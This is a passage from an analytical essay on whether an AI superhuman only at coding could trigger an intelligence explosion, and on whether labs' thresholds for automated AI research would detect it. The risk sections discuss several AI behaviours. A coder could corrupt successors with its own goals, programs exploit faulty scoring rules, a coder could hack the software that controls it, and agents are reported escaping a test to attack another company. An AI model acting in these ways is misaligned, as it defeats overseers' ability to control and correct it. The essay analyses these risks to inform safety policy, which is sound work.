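On these figures the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong, far less than Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times. Much of the difference could come from the staff's fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was 1.5 times, the loop would have to be about six times as strong, which is within Naam's range. The value of 1 for the returns to research is also uncertain, because it comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut that overstated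 the returns in chess.

Tadepalli gets a more even result from trends in AI's efficiency and in the share of research tasks it can do. He estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and the returns for the share of tasks at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, which covered the uncertainty in every input. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

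Tadepalli's more comfortable figure, 3.45, is less reliable for a super-coder because it rests on METR's time horizons, which come from software and research tasks that AI can complete and testers can score. If AI is slower to learn the parts of research without a clear score, as the experiments on research taste suggest, the share of tasks left to people will shrink more slowly than this figure implies. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

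The loop could cross the threshold soon if Anthropic's staff polls are right, but the polls are very weak evidence. The estimated gain in output tripled between Mythos Preview in March and the best internal model in October. At 15% per point, that increase would meet the condition of Cunningham and colleagues if the two models were less than about seven points apart.

Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI can improve only some parts of a training run, the other parts limit the overall gain, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.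 A super-coder would probably start with the same kind of work, and its progress would slow once it had used up those improvements, unless it had also learned to design better networks.

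## How better code could lead to general ability

Even if the loop became self-sustaining, an AI could keep getting better at software for years without getting better at diagnosing illnesses or running a business. An explosion in the full sense requires the improvement to spread to other abilities. Chalmers worked out in 2010 what that would take. His argument doesn't assume that intelligence is a single quantity, so it suits a system that is superhuman at one thing.

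### Chalmers's two conditions

Chalmers describes a capacity *G* that amplifies itself and a capacity *H* that is anything else people care about, such as the ability to do science. In one of his examples, *G* is programming ability and *H* is a specific kind of reasoning. This example is very close to the narrow proposal.

His first condition concerns *G* alone. Let *G*(*x*) be how much of the capacity a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) the most that *x* could build into another system. *G* amplifies itself if people can build a system with more of it than they have, and if every later increase in *G* raises *G*′ by at least the same factor. If the first system has *δ* times the human level, where *δ* is above 1, the *n*-th has at least *δ*^*n* times that level. At *δ* = 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

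The second condition is that for any level of *H*, however high, some level of *G* guarantees it. Chalmers calls this loose tracking, because *H* doesn't have to rise in proportion to *G*.

A narrow super-coder might meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose each generation is 1.5 times as good at software design as the last. The table shows three ways another ability might depend on software design, with both abilities starting at 1.

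| Generation | Software design (*G*) | Other ability if *H* = *G* | Other ability if *H* = *G*^0.1 | Other ability if *H* = 2 − 1/*G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 58 | 58 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3,325 | 2.25 | 1.9997 |

In the last column, the other ability never doubles, so the second condition fails. With *H* = *G*^0.1 the condition holds, since *H* has no ceiling, but a tenfold gain in *H* would take 57 generations and require software design to become ten billion times better. Loose tracking guarantees that other abilities will follow eventually, but not necessarily before the loop runs out of improvements.

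Chalmers also gives a weaker version of the second condition, in which *G* has to track only the ability to create systems that have *H*, not *H* itself. This helps the narrow proposal a good deal. He notes that skill at design is unlikely to make a system happy, but it might well go with skill at creating happy systems. In the same way, a coder with no medical judgement might be able to build an excellent doctor. It would still have to do so, though, and a coder that built only better coders would leave that ability unused. Chalmers suspected that enough capacities would rise with design ability to make an explosion interesting, but he left open how many.

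In *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to his critics and repeated a parody of Good's argument that came from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" surpasses everyone at teaching, including teaching teachers, and so could produce even better teachers, who would produce better ones still. Chalmers doubted the first condition here, that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better. The parody also raises a doubt about the second condition, because successive teachers might become superb at training one another without getting any better at explaining physics.

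### Building a system that learns

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine good enough at AI research could give itself whatever else it lacked. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to one chapter of the book, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to gain control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI skilled at intelligence amplification, or increasing its own intelligence, could use that skill to build the others. A reader's notes on the same chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote Bostrom as saying that such a system could develop skills such as empathy and political acumen as needed.

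In *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom writes that different forms of superintelligence have different direct reach, meaning the tasks they are especially good at. Their indirect reach is the same, because each form could eventually be used to create the others.

In a modern laboratory, the coder would give a model diplomatic skill through training rather than by programming it line by line. The coder would improve the training code or the network's architecture so that the model learned more from each example, then train it on records of diplomacy. The same improvement would help with medicine and law, so a single software improvement could raise many abilities at once.

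The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of psychology. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence in a very different way from humans, so the designer wouldn't need to understand human thought first. The history of neural networks supports this answer. Developers trained models that could write essays, although nobody had a theory of how people write them.

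It is less clear that a super-coder would have the intelligence amplification superpower, which includes everything needed to make a mind more intelligent, research taste as well as programming. A coder without research taste would have only part of it.

The word "intelligence" can also hide a gap in Bostrom's argument. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor finds three meanings of the word in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most mental tasks that people can do, a single quantity that measures general mental effectiveness, and skill at prediction and planning. Amplifying intelligence improves everything automatically if it is a single quantity, but if it is a collection of abilities, someone has to show that improving one improves the rest. According to the reader's notes, Bostrom warned that a machine with an IQ of 6,455 might consist of special-purpose algorithms that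 are good at IQ questions and not much else.

Even a system that learns more efficiently needs data. Suppose a model needs 10,000 complete negotiations, with their outcomes, to become an expert negotiator. If a company can record 500 a year, collecting them would take 20 years. A system that needed a tenth as many examples would cut this to two years, which is still slow compared with coding, where a model can write thousands of programs overnight and test each one immediately.

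The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen similarly objected to Chalmers that human intelligence depends on having a body in a rich environment. Chalmers replied that developers could give an AI both by putting it in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings. This shows that a general AI is possible, but not that it could be developed quickly. A robot can gain experience only as fast as events happen around it, and a simulated negotiation is only as realistic as its designer's knowledge of negotiators allows.

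The coder would have some ways around the shortage. Most professions have an enormous written record, and a better learner might get much more out of it than current models do. It could also pay for help. *Superintelligence 8* points out that an AI with superhuman social skills could persuade human researchers to do its AI research, and that one with plenty of money could probably get the same help. A super-coder could earn that money by selling software, then hire negotiators to teach its successor, though its pace would then depend on the people it hired.

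### Writing a program for each task

A coder might not need a general learner. Computers have beaten people at many narrow tasks with quite simple methods. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and programs that imitate evolution have designed radio antennas that worked better than human designs. Some of these programs took people years to write. According to an argument that has circulated on LessWrong, an AI programmer could do the same work in minutes, and so could write a superhuman specialized program whenever it met a new problem. For example, an AI that played chess poorly could still win if it could write a program like Deep Blue before the game.

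The argument works only for tasks that somebody can specify well enough. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine exactly who has won. Success in music is harder to specify. A central example in the same LessWrong debate was Emily Howell, a program by the composer David Cope that composes original pieces. One side counted it among the machines that outdo people. The other side asked what problem it solved better than a human composer. If the problem was to write the music Cope wanted, nobody knew whether the program did it better, because no human composer had tried.

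Most valuable work, like composing music, lacks the precisely defined goal that chess has. "Run this hospital well" isn't a specification, and turning it into one requires deciding how to weigh waiting times against costs and how much risk to accept. This difficulty held back automatic programming in the 1980s. A super-coder with moderate ability elsewhere could write a first version and ask people what was wrong with it, but the improvement would again depend on them.

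Choosing which programs to write also takes judgement. In the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, one reader imagined an intelligence that specialises in creating other specialised intelligences. It might be superb at building a machine for any given goal but terrible at choosing the goals. Another reader thought that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be one for acquiring skills, which produces specialised modules with practice but isn't clever in itself. That reader thought people work roughly this way and can become experts at something new only if it fits one of the forms of thought they were born with. A super-coder might have a similar limit, writing excellent specialist programs for problems that look like software and poor ones for other problems.

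### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a future built on specialised systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Hanson discussed it in a 2019 post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, collected in *Our Future*.

Drexler expects AI to consist of many services, such as translation, planning or image recognition, often from different companies. He describes AI development as a set of services too. One interprets what a customer wants, others suggest and test ways of providing it, and others monitor and upgrade the finished system. The blogger Peter McCluskey wrote that Drexler "removes the 'self-' from recursive self-improvement". In Drexler's view, doing a task well and learning to do it well are separate jobs, so the translation service doesn't have to improve itself.

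In this picture, a narrow super-coder would be one of the development services. It would help produce a better service for each new task, and the collection would come to do almost anything that people can do. The fourth step could then succeed without any single system becoming general. People would still specify much of what the services should do. In McCluskey's example of curing cancer, people would divide the problem into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each goal was acceptable. He guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or months compared with a single agent that did everything.

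Drexler's critics thought a unified system would eventually outperform separate services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would probably come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he pointed out that in deep learning, a single network trained on a whole task has usually ended up outperforming a system that people divided into parts, as in computer vision and language processing. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, that many services would need the same underlying abilities, and that combining modules to perform a new task requires a broad understanding of the world.

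Hanson thought the critics imagined future AI as a unified system with little internal structure. He compared the question of whether one giant AI will emerge to the question of why some firms are large and others small. A firm makes a part itself when the part has to fit closely with its other decisions, and buys it when a simple contract will do. Most scholars don't expect a few giant firms to take over an unregulated economy, and Hanson saw no better reason to expect one giant AI.

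Events since 2019 have favoured Shah on the central point. The leading coding systems run on general models that also translate, write and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler pictured a separate service for each task. But developers surround these models with scaffolds that call search engines, compilers and other specialised programs, so the systems still have many separate parts. A super-coder could improve the scaffolds and specialised programs without changing the general model.

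### Practice at coding as practice at reasoning

Training a model to code might also improve its other abilities more directly. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so adjusting them to improve its programming can change how it does everything else. To fix a bug, a model has to break a problem into parts, keep track of what each part has done and notice when two of its assumptions conflict. If training strengthens these habits in general, the model should also get better at following a legal argument or planning a journey. Yudkowsky may have had something like this in mind when he called coding "such a general task".

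A model can also turn other problems into programming problems. If it is asked how fast a disease will spread, for example, it can write and run a simulation, which replaces hard reasoning with easier programming. As it gets better at programming, it can handle more questions this way.

Neither mechanism supplies facts. A model can't learn from debugging which drugs interact badly, and someone has to measure how infectious a disease is before a model can simulate an epidemic accurately. Some habits that help with code may also do harm elsewhere. A programmer with a good test suite can try a dozen fixes and keep the one that passes, but a surgeon or someone trying to repair a friendship can't work that way.

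Measuring how much training on code improves other abilities requires a controlled comparison. A researcher would have to train one copy of a model on code and another copy for just as long on something else, and test both on subjects that neither was trained on. Comparing successive versions of commercial models can't isolate the effect of code, because their developers add code, mathematics, conversation and many other kinds of data between versions.

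Existing results give only hints about whether better coding leads to general ability. The Self-Taught Optimizer's rewritten improver helped much more with some new coding tasks than with others, and Anthropic's best model did little better than chance at judging research proposals. These results show that a model can be excellent at coding but have weak judgement in the field it writes code for, though they don't show how much coding practice contributed to the models' other skills.

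The difference between Anthropic's capability index and Epoch's also suggests that coding practice does not improve all abilities in proportion. Claude Mythos Preview pulled ahead of the trend only on the index that probably gives coding more weight.

### Intelligence as many separate skills

Hanson thinks that people who hope to spread ability from one domain to all of them misunderstand what intelligence is. In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 review of Bostrom's book that also appears in *Our Future*, he defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains do these tasks using many specialised modules refined by evolution, and computers use libraries of software. A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Intelligence is only the name for having those modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

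People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and Hanson argues that separate modules would produce this pattern even without a general ability. For example, if a brain has 100 modules and each task draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random, two tasks will share about 25. If the modules' quality varies independently from person to person, the correlation between people's scores on the two tasks will be about 25/50, or 0.5. Anyone who gave people a set of such tests would seem to find a general ability, although there is none in this example. In his summary of the reasons Hanson gave in a later book, Muehlhauser lists brain studies as part of Hanson's evidence that many distinct modules contribute to each task.

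In the same example, a coder that perfected all 50 of the modules it used for programming would also have perfected about half of those needed for a typical non-programming task. The other half would be no better, so the improvement might make little difference to tasks where the result is only as good as the weakest part, as in surgery.

Hanson applied the argument to learning as well. He said that a small project hoping to pull ahead by specialising in innovation itself would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, which contradicts Yudkowsky's belief that architecture was the bottleneck. He compared the idea of a single project inventing superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and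 imagines forging one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he made the same point about tools, saying that most of their value lies in the more specific ones.

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby went further. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he argued that a program that makes a system intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. Brains are tiny compared with the world, so each mental program compresses its subject by discarding nearly all the information about it, and what it discards may be essential for understanding another subject. He concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that minds become more intelligent by adding qualitatively different programs, each an "idiot savant" about its own domain.

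Tooby's law is too strong as a description of trained networks. It implies that each improvement to a super-coder's coding would tend to make it worse at other things unless something else made up for the loss. But one architecture and one training procedure now produce models that translate, write programs and summarise legal documents, and adding a subject doesn't usually ruin the others. Tooby's argument about compression better supports a weaker claim, that a system of limited size can't be the best possible at everything.

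Hanson's view has also held up only in part, since he would not have expected a single learning procedure to yield so many skills. Similarly, people who think the brain is mainly a general learner accept that adults have specialised modules, but hold that most of these develop through experience and were not separately built by evolution. If they are right, an improvement to the learner would improve every module it produced. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that modules are important in brains and in several branches of AI research, and that mainstream researchers still pay them too little attention.

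Both sides could be largely right. Models learn through a general procedure, which a superhuman coder could improve. But they use it to learn a vast amount of specific content, most of which came from people who wrote down what they knew about their own subjects.

### How a loop can accelerate and stay narrow

An AI that improves itself has to decide which changes to keep, and this decision could make it narrow even if its learning procedure is general. Suppose that in each round the system builds 100 candidate successors, runs them on a set of programming tests and keeps the one with the highest score. Existing self-rewriting programs select changes in this way because programming tests need few resources and run automatically.

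The effect on the system's other abilities depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between how a change affects coding and how it affects everything else. If both effects follow a bell curve across the candidates, the best coder of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average at coding. Its expected gain elsewhere, also in standard deviations, is only *ρ* times as large. The table assumes that the average candidate is no better than its parent and that the spread stays the same for ten rounds.

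| Correlation (*ρ*) | Total gain in coding, in standard deviations | Expected total gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 25 | −5 |

The system improves at coding equally fast in every row. Better coding would let it build its next candidates faster or come up with better ones, so the loop could speed up whatever the value of *ρ*. Programming scores alone would show the same acceleration in a system that was becoming general and in one that was slowly getting worse at everything else. The bottom row is a mild form of Tooby's law.

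The correlation between coding ability and general ability probably weakens as models improve. Early improvements to a weak model are likely to be broad, such as fewer careless slips and a better memory for what it has already read. Later improvements in programming scores may come from knowledge of particular compilers or tricks for particular kinds of bug, which help with little else. The growth in efficiency that Ord describes wouldn't change this, because running more copies of a coder on the same chips increases the amount of programming they can do without making them better at other work, such as medicine.

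Adding other subjects to the tests would fix the problem wherever good tests exist. Mathematics has them, since a program can check a formal proof. In medicine the true test is whether patients recover, which takes months and requires real patients. A superhuman coder could write substitutes, such as a simulated patient or a second model that grades advice, and they would presumably be good. But a substitute can be wrong without anybody noticing, and a system that makes thousands of attempts will tend to exploit its mistakes, as the Self-Taught Optimizer's programs did with a much simpler scoring rule.

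A developer who wanted a general system would therefore do better to use some of the coder's output to collect real-world results, even though this would slow the self-improvement loop. Competition could discourage this, because if two laboratories start level and one selects only on programming tests, that laboratory will be ahead on coding for as long as coding decides the race.

### Joining specialists together

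If the coder managed to produce a strong specialist for each of many fields, it might reach general ability by connecting them. Armstrong wrote that this was his usual picture of how a dangerous general AI could arise, but he also questioned it. People working with computers and people working in institutions both combine different kinds of intelligence, yet both have persistent blind spots. He wondered whether those failures were symptoms of a deeper problem, that generalising intelligence is very hard.

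He illustrated the doubt with a model that scores a system from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability. The system's power is the product of the three scores, so a very low score in any of them greatly reduces it. He then supposed that three quite different systems would take equal effort to build.

| Scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

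The specialist has more power, although the formula seems to favour balance. If two specialists scoring (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly, they would score (100, 100, 5) and have a power of 50,000. Armstrong considered the case where different types of minds combine badly and the pair scores only (21, 21, 5), for a power of about 2,200, which is less than either specialist had alone. He had no evidence for these numbers and offered them only as a possibility, but the example shows that the value of a network of specialists can depend almost entirely on how well its members work together.

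One reader thought that computer scientists had already solved the problem with the weighted majority algorithm, which combines the forecasts of many predictors by giving each a vote and reducing the vote of any that turns out to be wrong. Over time it does nearly as well as the best predictor in the group. Armstrong replied that this works when all the predictors are forecasting the same thing, whereas the challenge is to combine different areas. Another commenter gave the example of planning Columbus's voyage, which requires dividing limited time between charming the royal court for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. A specialist in each task could advise on that task, but none of them could say how much time the others deserved.

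Tooby described the same difficulty as an engineering problem. For every specialist, and every combination of specialists, the architecture has to identify the problems where activating it does more good than harm. Specialists also store information in different forms, so something has to translate between them, and there have to be rules for which one takes over when they disagree. Tooby learned how badly those rules can work when he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada and his fear of falling interfered with his need to reach safety.

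A super-coder would be well equipped to translate between data formats, which is ordinary programming, and language models can already exchange information in plain English, a common format that Tooby's mental modules lacked. Deciding which specialist to trust is harder. Tooby argued that evolution solved that problem by testing whole bundles of programs together, according to how many descendants their owners left. A super-coder would need a comparable test of the whole network, but most of a general system's work can't be scored quickly.

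The example of humans is also an argument against expecting specialists to win in the long run. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that humans, whose fairly general minds could train themselves for new tasks, became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution produced any animal specialised for those jobs. Armstrong wasn't sure that evolution was a good guide, but accepted that a minimum of understanding and planning helps a lot. He suggested that the most effective AI might have only that minimum of general ability, together with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow field.

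The narrow super-coder fits this description, since it is only moderately able outside software. It could follow instructions, read about a new field and ask people for help, so it might make a passable coordinator for the specialists it wrote. It would coordinate them badly at first and improve only as fast as it learned which of its decisions had worked.

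## Risks from a coding-only system and the thresholds set for it

Developers and governments will find it harder to decide when to take stronger precautions if an intelligence explosion can start from a system that is superhuman at coding but still looks mediocre at most other things. Such a system would probably be worse at seizing power by itself than the machine Good described.

### How the danger could go unnoticed

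Suppose a laboratory tests its models in ten fields, where 100 is the score of a top human expert, and plans to strengthen its precautions when the average reaches 90. A super-coder that scores 100 in programming and 50 in the other nine fields averages 55. If the programming test can't go above 100, a successor that is ten times better at designing software also averages 55. The laboratory would see no change in the average while its models were becoming much better at building AI.

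Testing the coder for dangerous abilities might not help either, because its successor could do the harm. An evaluator could correctly find that the coder knows little about biology or politics, and the laboratory could then use it to build a model that knows a lot about both. Tests before public release come too late if the laboratory first uses the new model for its own research. The Indian Express reports that METR identified three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz speculated that one of them might be highly specialised for internal tasks, or that the company might be holding it back for fear of helping its rivals. Either would also be a good reason for a laboratory to keep a super-coder in-house.

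The warning period could also be short. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a public report on those risks every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research. If AI were advancing at ten times the normal pace, it would make ten months' worth of progress in those 30 days.

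Ord considers faster progress dangerous in itself, because it would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI capabilities would advance faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between releases would leave no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A leading company would also gain more from a small head start, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead equals 30 months of ordinary progress.

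Ord also warns that a single misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. A super-coder would need few other abilities to do this. It would write the training code, prepare the data and perhaps write the tests for its successor, and it could use any of these to pass on its own goals. A coder that has learned to exploit faulty scoring rules, as the Self-Taught Optimizer's programs did, could also corrupt the next system accidentally by writing faulty rules for it.

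### Why a narrow system might be easier to supervise

A system that is weak at planning, persuasion and understanding people lacks much of what it would need to take control. It would struggle to talk an engineer into giving it more access, or to guess which of its actions would look suspicious. People would still choose its goals and decide how many chips it gets. Training a successor takes a lot of chips, so a laboratory could stop the self-improvement loop by refusing to schedule the training run, even if nobody there understood the new code.

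Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* against treating exceptional performance on one mental task as evidence of a complete path to extinction. To cause a catastrophe on its own, an AI would typically need a combination of capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence, and the safeguards would have to fail. People can also delegate work without losing control, because they can keep the right to make the important decisions, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

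These are good reasons to think that a super-coder would be safer than an equally skilled programmer that was also a superb strategist. But Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a system can be hard to control without surpassing people in every field, if its users deploy it widely enough or connect it to important decisions. An engineer who must approve a thousand changes a day has the authority to stop any of them but may not understand them. People can also supply the abilities the system lacks. A criminal group could do its own planning and persuasion and leave the programming to the AI.

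A coding-only system's weakness at manipulating people is a safety advantage only as long as its successors improve at software alone. If they become general, they gain the abilities it lacked, including manipulation, and their supervisors may still be relying on methods that worked because the earlier systems were bad at deceiving people.

### Coding skill and cyber capability

Laboratories control an AI's goals and computing power largely through software, including passwords, permissions, activity logs and the program that assigns jobs to chips. A super-coder that could break into software might get around these controls without having to persuade anyone.

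Breaking into software and writing it take similar skills. An attacker reads a program to find things it can do that its author didn't intend, and looks for memory errors of the kind that Yudkowsky's codic cortex would detect. Writing exploits is also a verifiable task, because an attempt to break into a test system either works or fails. Developers can therefore train a model to attack software much as they train it to write software.

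Coding and hacking skills have risen together in recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model is an advance in coding and has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. It did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. These are general models, so the results can't show how much of the cyber skill came from coding. But they give a reason to expect that a super-coder would be a formidable hacker unless its developers had deliberately prevented it.

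In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the model had exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own code to reach the open internet. He thought OpenAI had a lot of explaining to do if that was not Critical. Another expert thought the level might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

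OpenAI had rated its newest model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and in September it named Astra its first model at that level. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects both the attack and the evidence about Astra to the company's work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training.

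Defenders can use the same skills. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems after it postponed training its next model. A laboratory can search its own code before it gives a new model much freedom, but a company in a race may not want to take the time. The argument that a coding-only system is easy to supervise holds only if its supervisors don't rely on software that it can break.

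### How developers define the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's threshold can be crossed in two ways under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. The first is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

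In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. At twice the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold increase. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

Anthropic's earlier policy had a separate level for AI that could fully automate entry-level research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked large accelerations that might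 come before full automation. A system that is superhuman only at coding could cause such an acceleration.

Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in the autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

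On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its sale of shares, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. Mowshowitz objected to the first statement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He saw no basis for confidence that Mythos 5.2 fell short, because METR had just reported close to a doubling with an internal model of similar ability.

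OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as an excellent mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's announcements about Astra's Critical rating concern cybersecurity and don't show whether the model has reached either level for self-improvement.

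The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains what would count as a superhuman research scientist, or which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. It also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

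| Developer | What the thresholds test | What should follow | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement of the research staff, or twice the overall pace | Stronger security, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports | Met in November 2026, by expectation |
| OpenAI | High: help with research engineering. Critical: superhuman research or five times the pace | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No announcement that a model is Critical for self-improvement |
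| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress, or automation of a research team | Stronger security and a review of the safety case, including before large-scale internal use | Neither level reached by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which predates the company's newer models |

Anthropic describes its own measures as plans. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop the loop, because Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. It may also choose to pause at other times.

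### Whether the thresholds would catch a super-coder

A super-coder could fall short of every threshold that requires AI to replace researchers. It might do all the work of Anthropic's engineers but be unable to replace the whole staff because it lacks the scientists' research taste. OpenAI's High level is the closest match for a super-coder's abilities because it concerns help with engineering.

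Thresholds based on pace avoid this problem, since faster progress counts whatever the AI is good at. But they may be set too high for a system that only codes. If coding is half the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a doubling, which would barely reach Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the pace, which is impossible unless coding is at least 80% of the work. A super-coder could therefore do most of a laboratory's engineering without triggering either threshold, and the pace might pass them only after its successors had acquired research taste.

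A slowdown from other causes can hide the acceleration from AI. If a shortage of chips halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it again, progress would continue at its old rate. Anthropic's threshold would not be crossed, even though the laboratory would now depend on AI for half of its progress. Anthropic clarified in July that it would not count such a case, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is reasonable for detecting an explosion in progress, but it gives less warning of one that could begin when the shortage ends.

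The pace is also hard to measure promptly. Even with a year of benchmark scores, METR's confidence interval for the acceleration included values above and below 2. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had recognised a significant past acceleration only after it happened. The cause of an acceleration is even harder to determine. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic attributing an earlier jump in capability to human research and admitting that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

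Anthropic's decision to count expected acceleration is the best remedy in any of the three frameworks, because the company doesn't have to wait for benchmark scores to show it. But outsiders can't check the expectation. Anthropic removed material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including forecasts for future models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from that report, before the November determination, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

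The thresholds for automated research would probably detect a super-coder's effects eventually, but they are not reliable enough to detect the system in time. A cyber test might catch it sooner, because a super-coder is likely to be good at the skills the test measures. OpenAI's cyber rating for Astra led to stronger controls during development. But a cyber threshold prompts developers to guard against break-ins, and they would also need to check what the coder was building into its successor.

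Some precautions don't depend on detecting a threshold. Ord mentions enforced pauses and monthly limits on how much capabilities may increase. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and create its successors without meaningful human oversight. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait.

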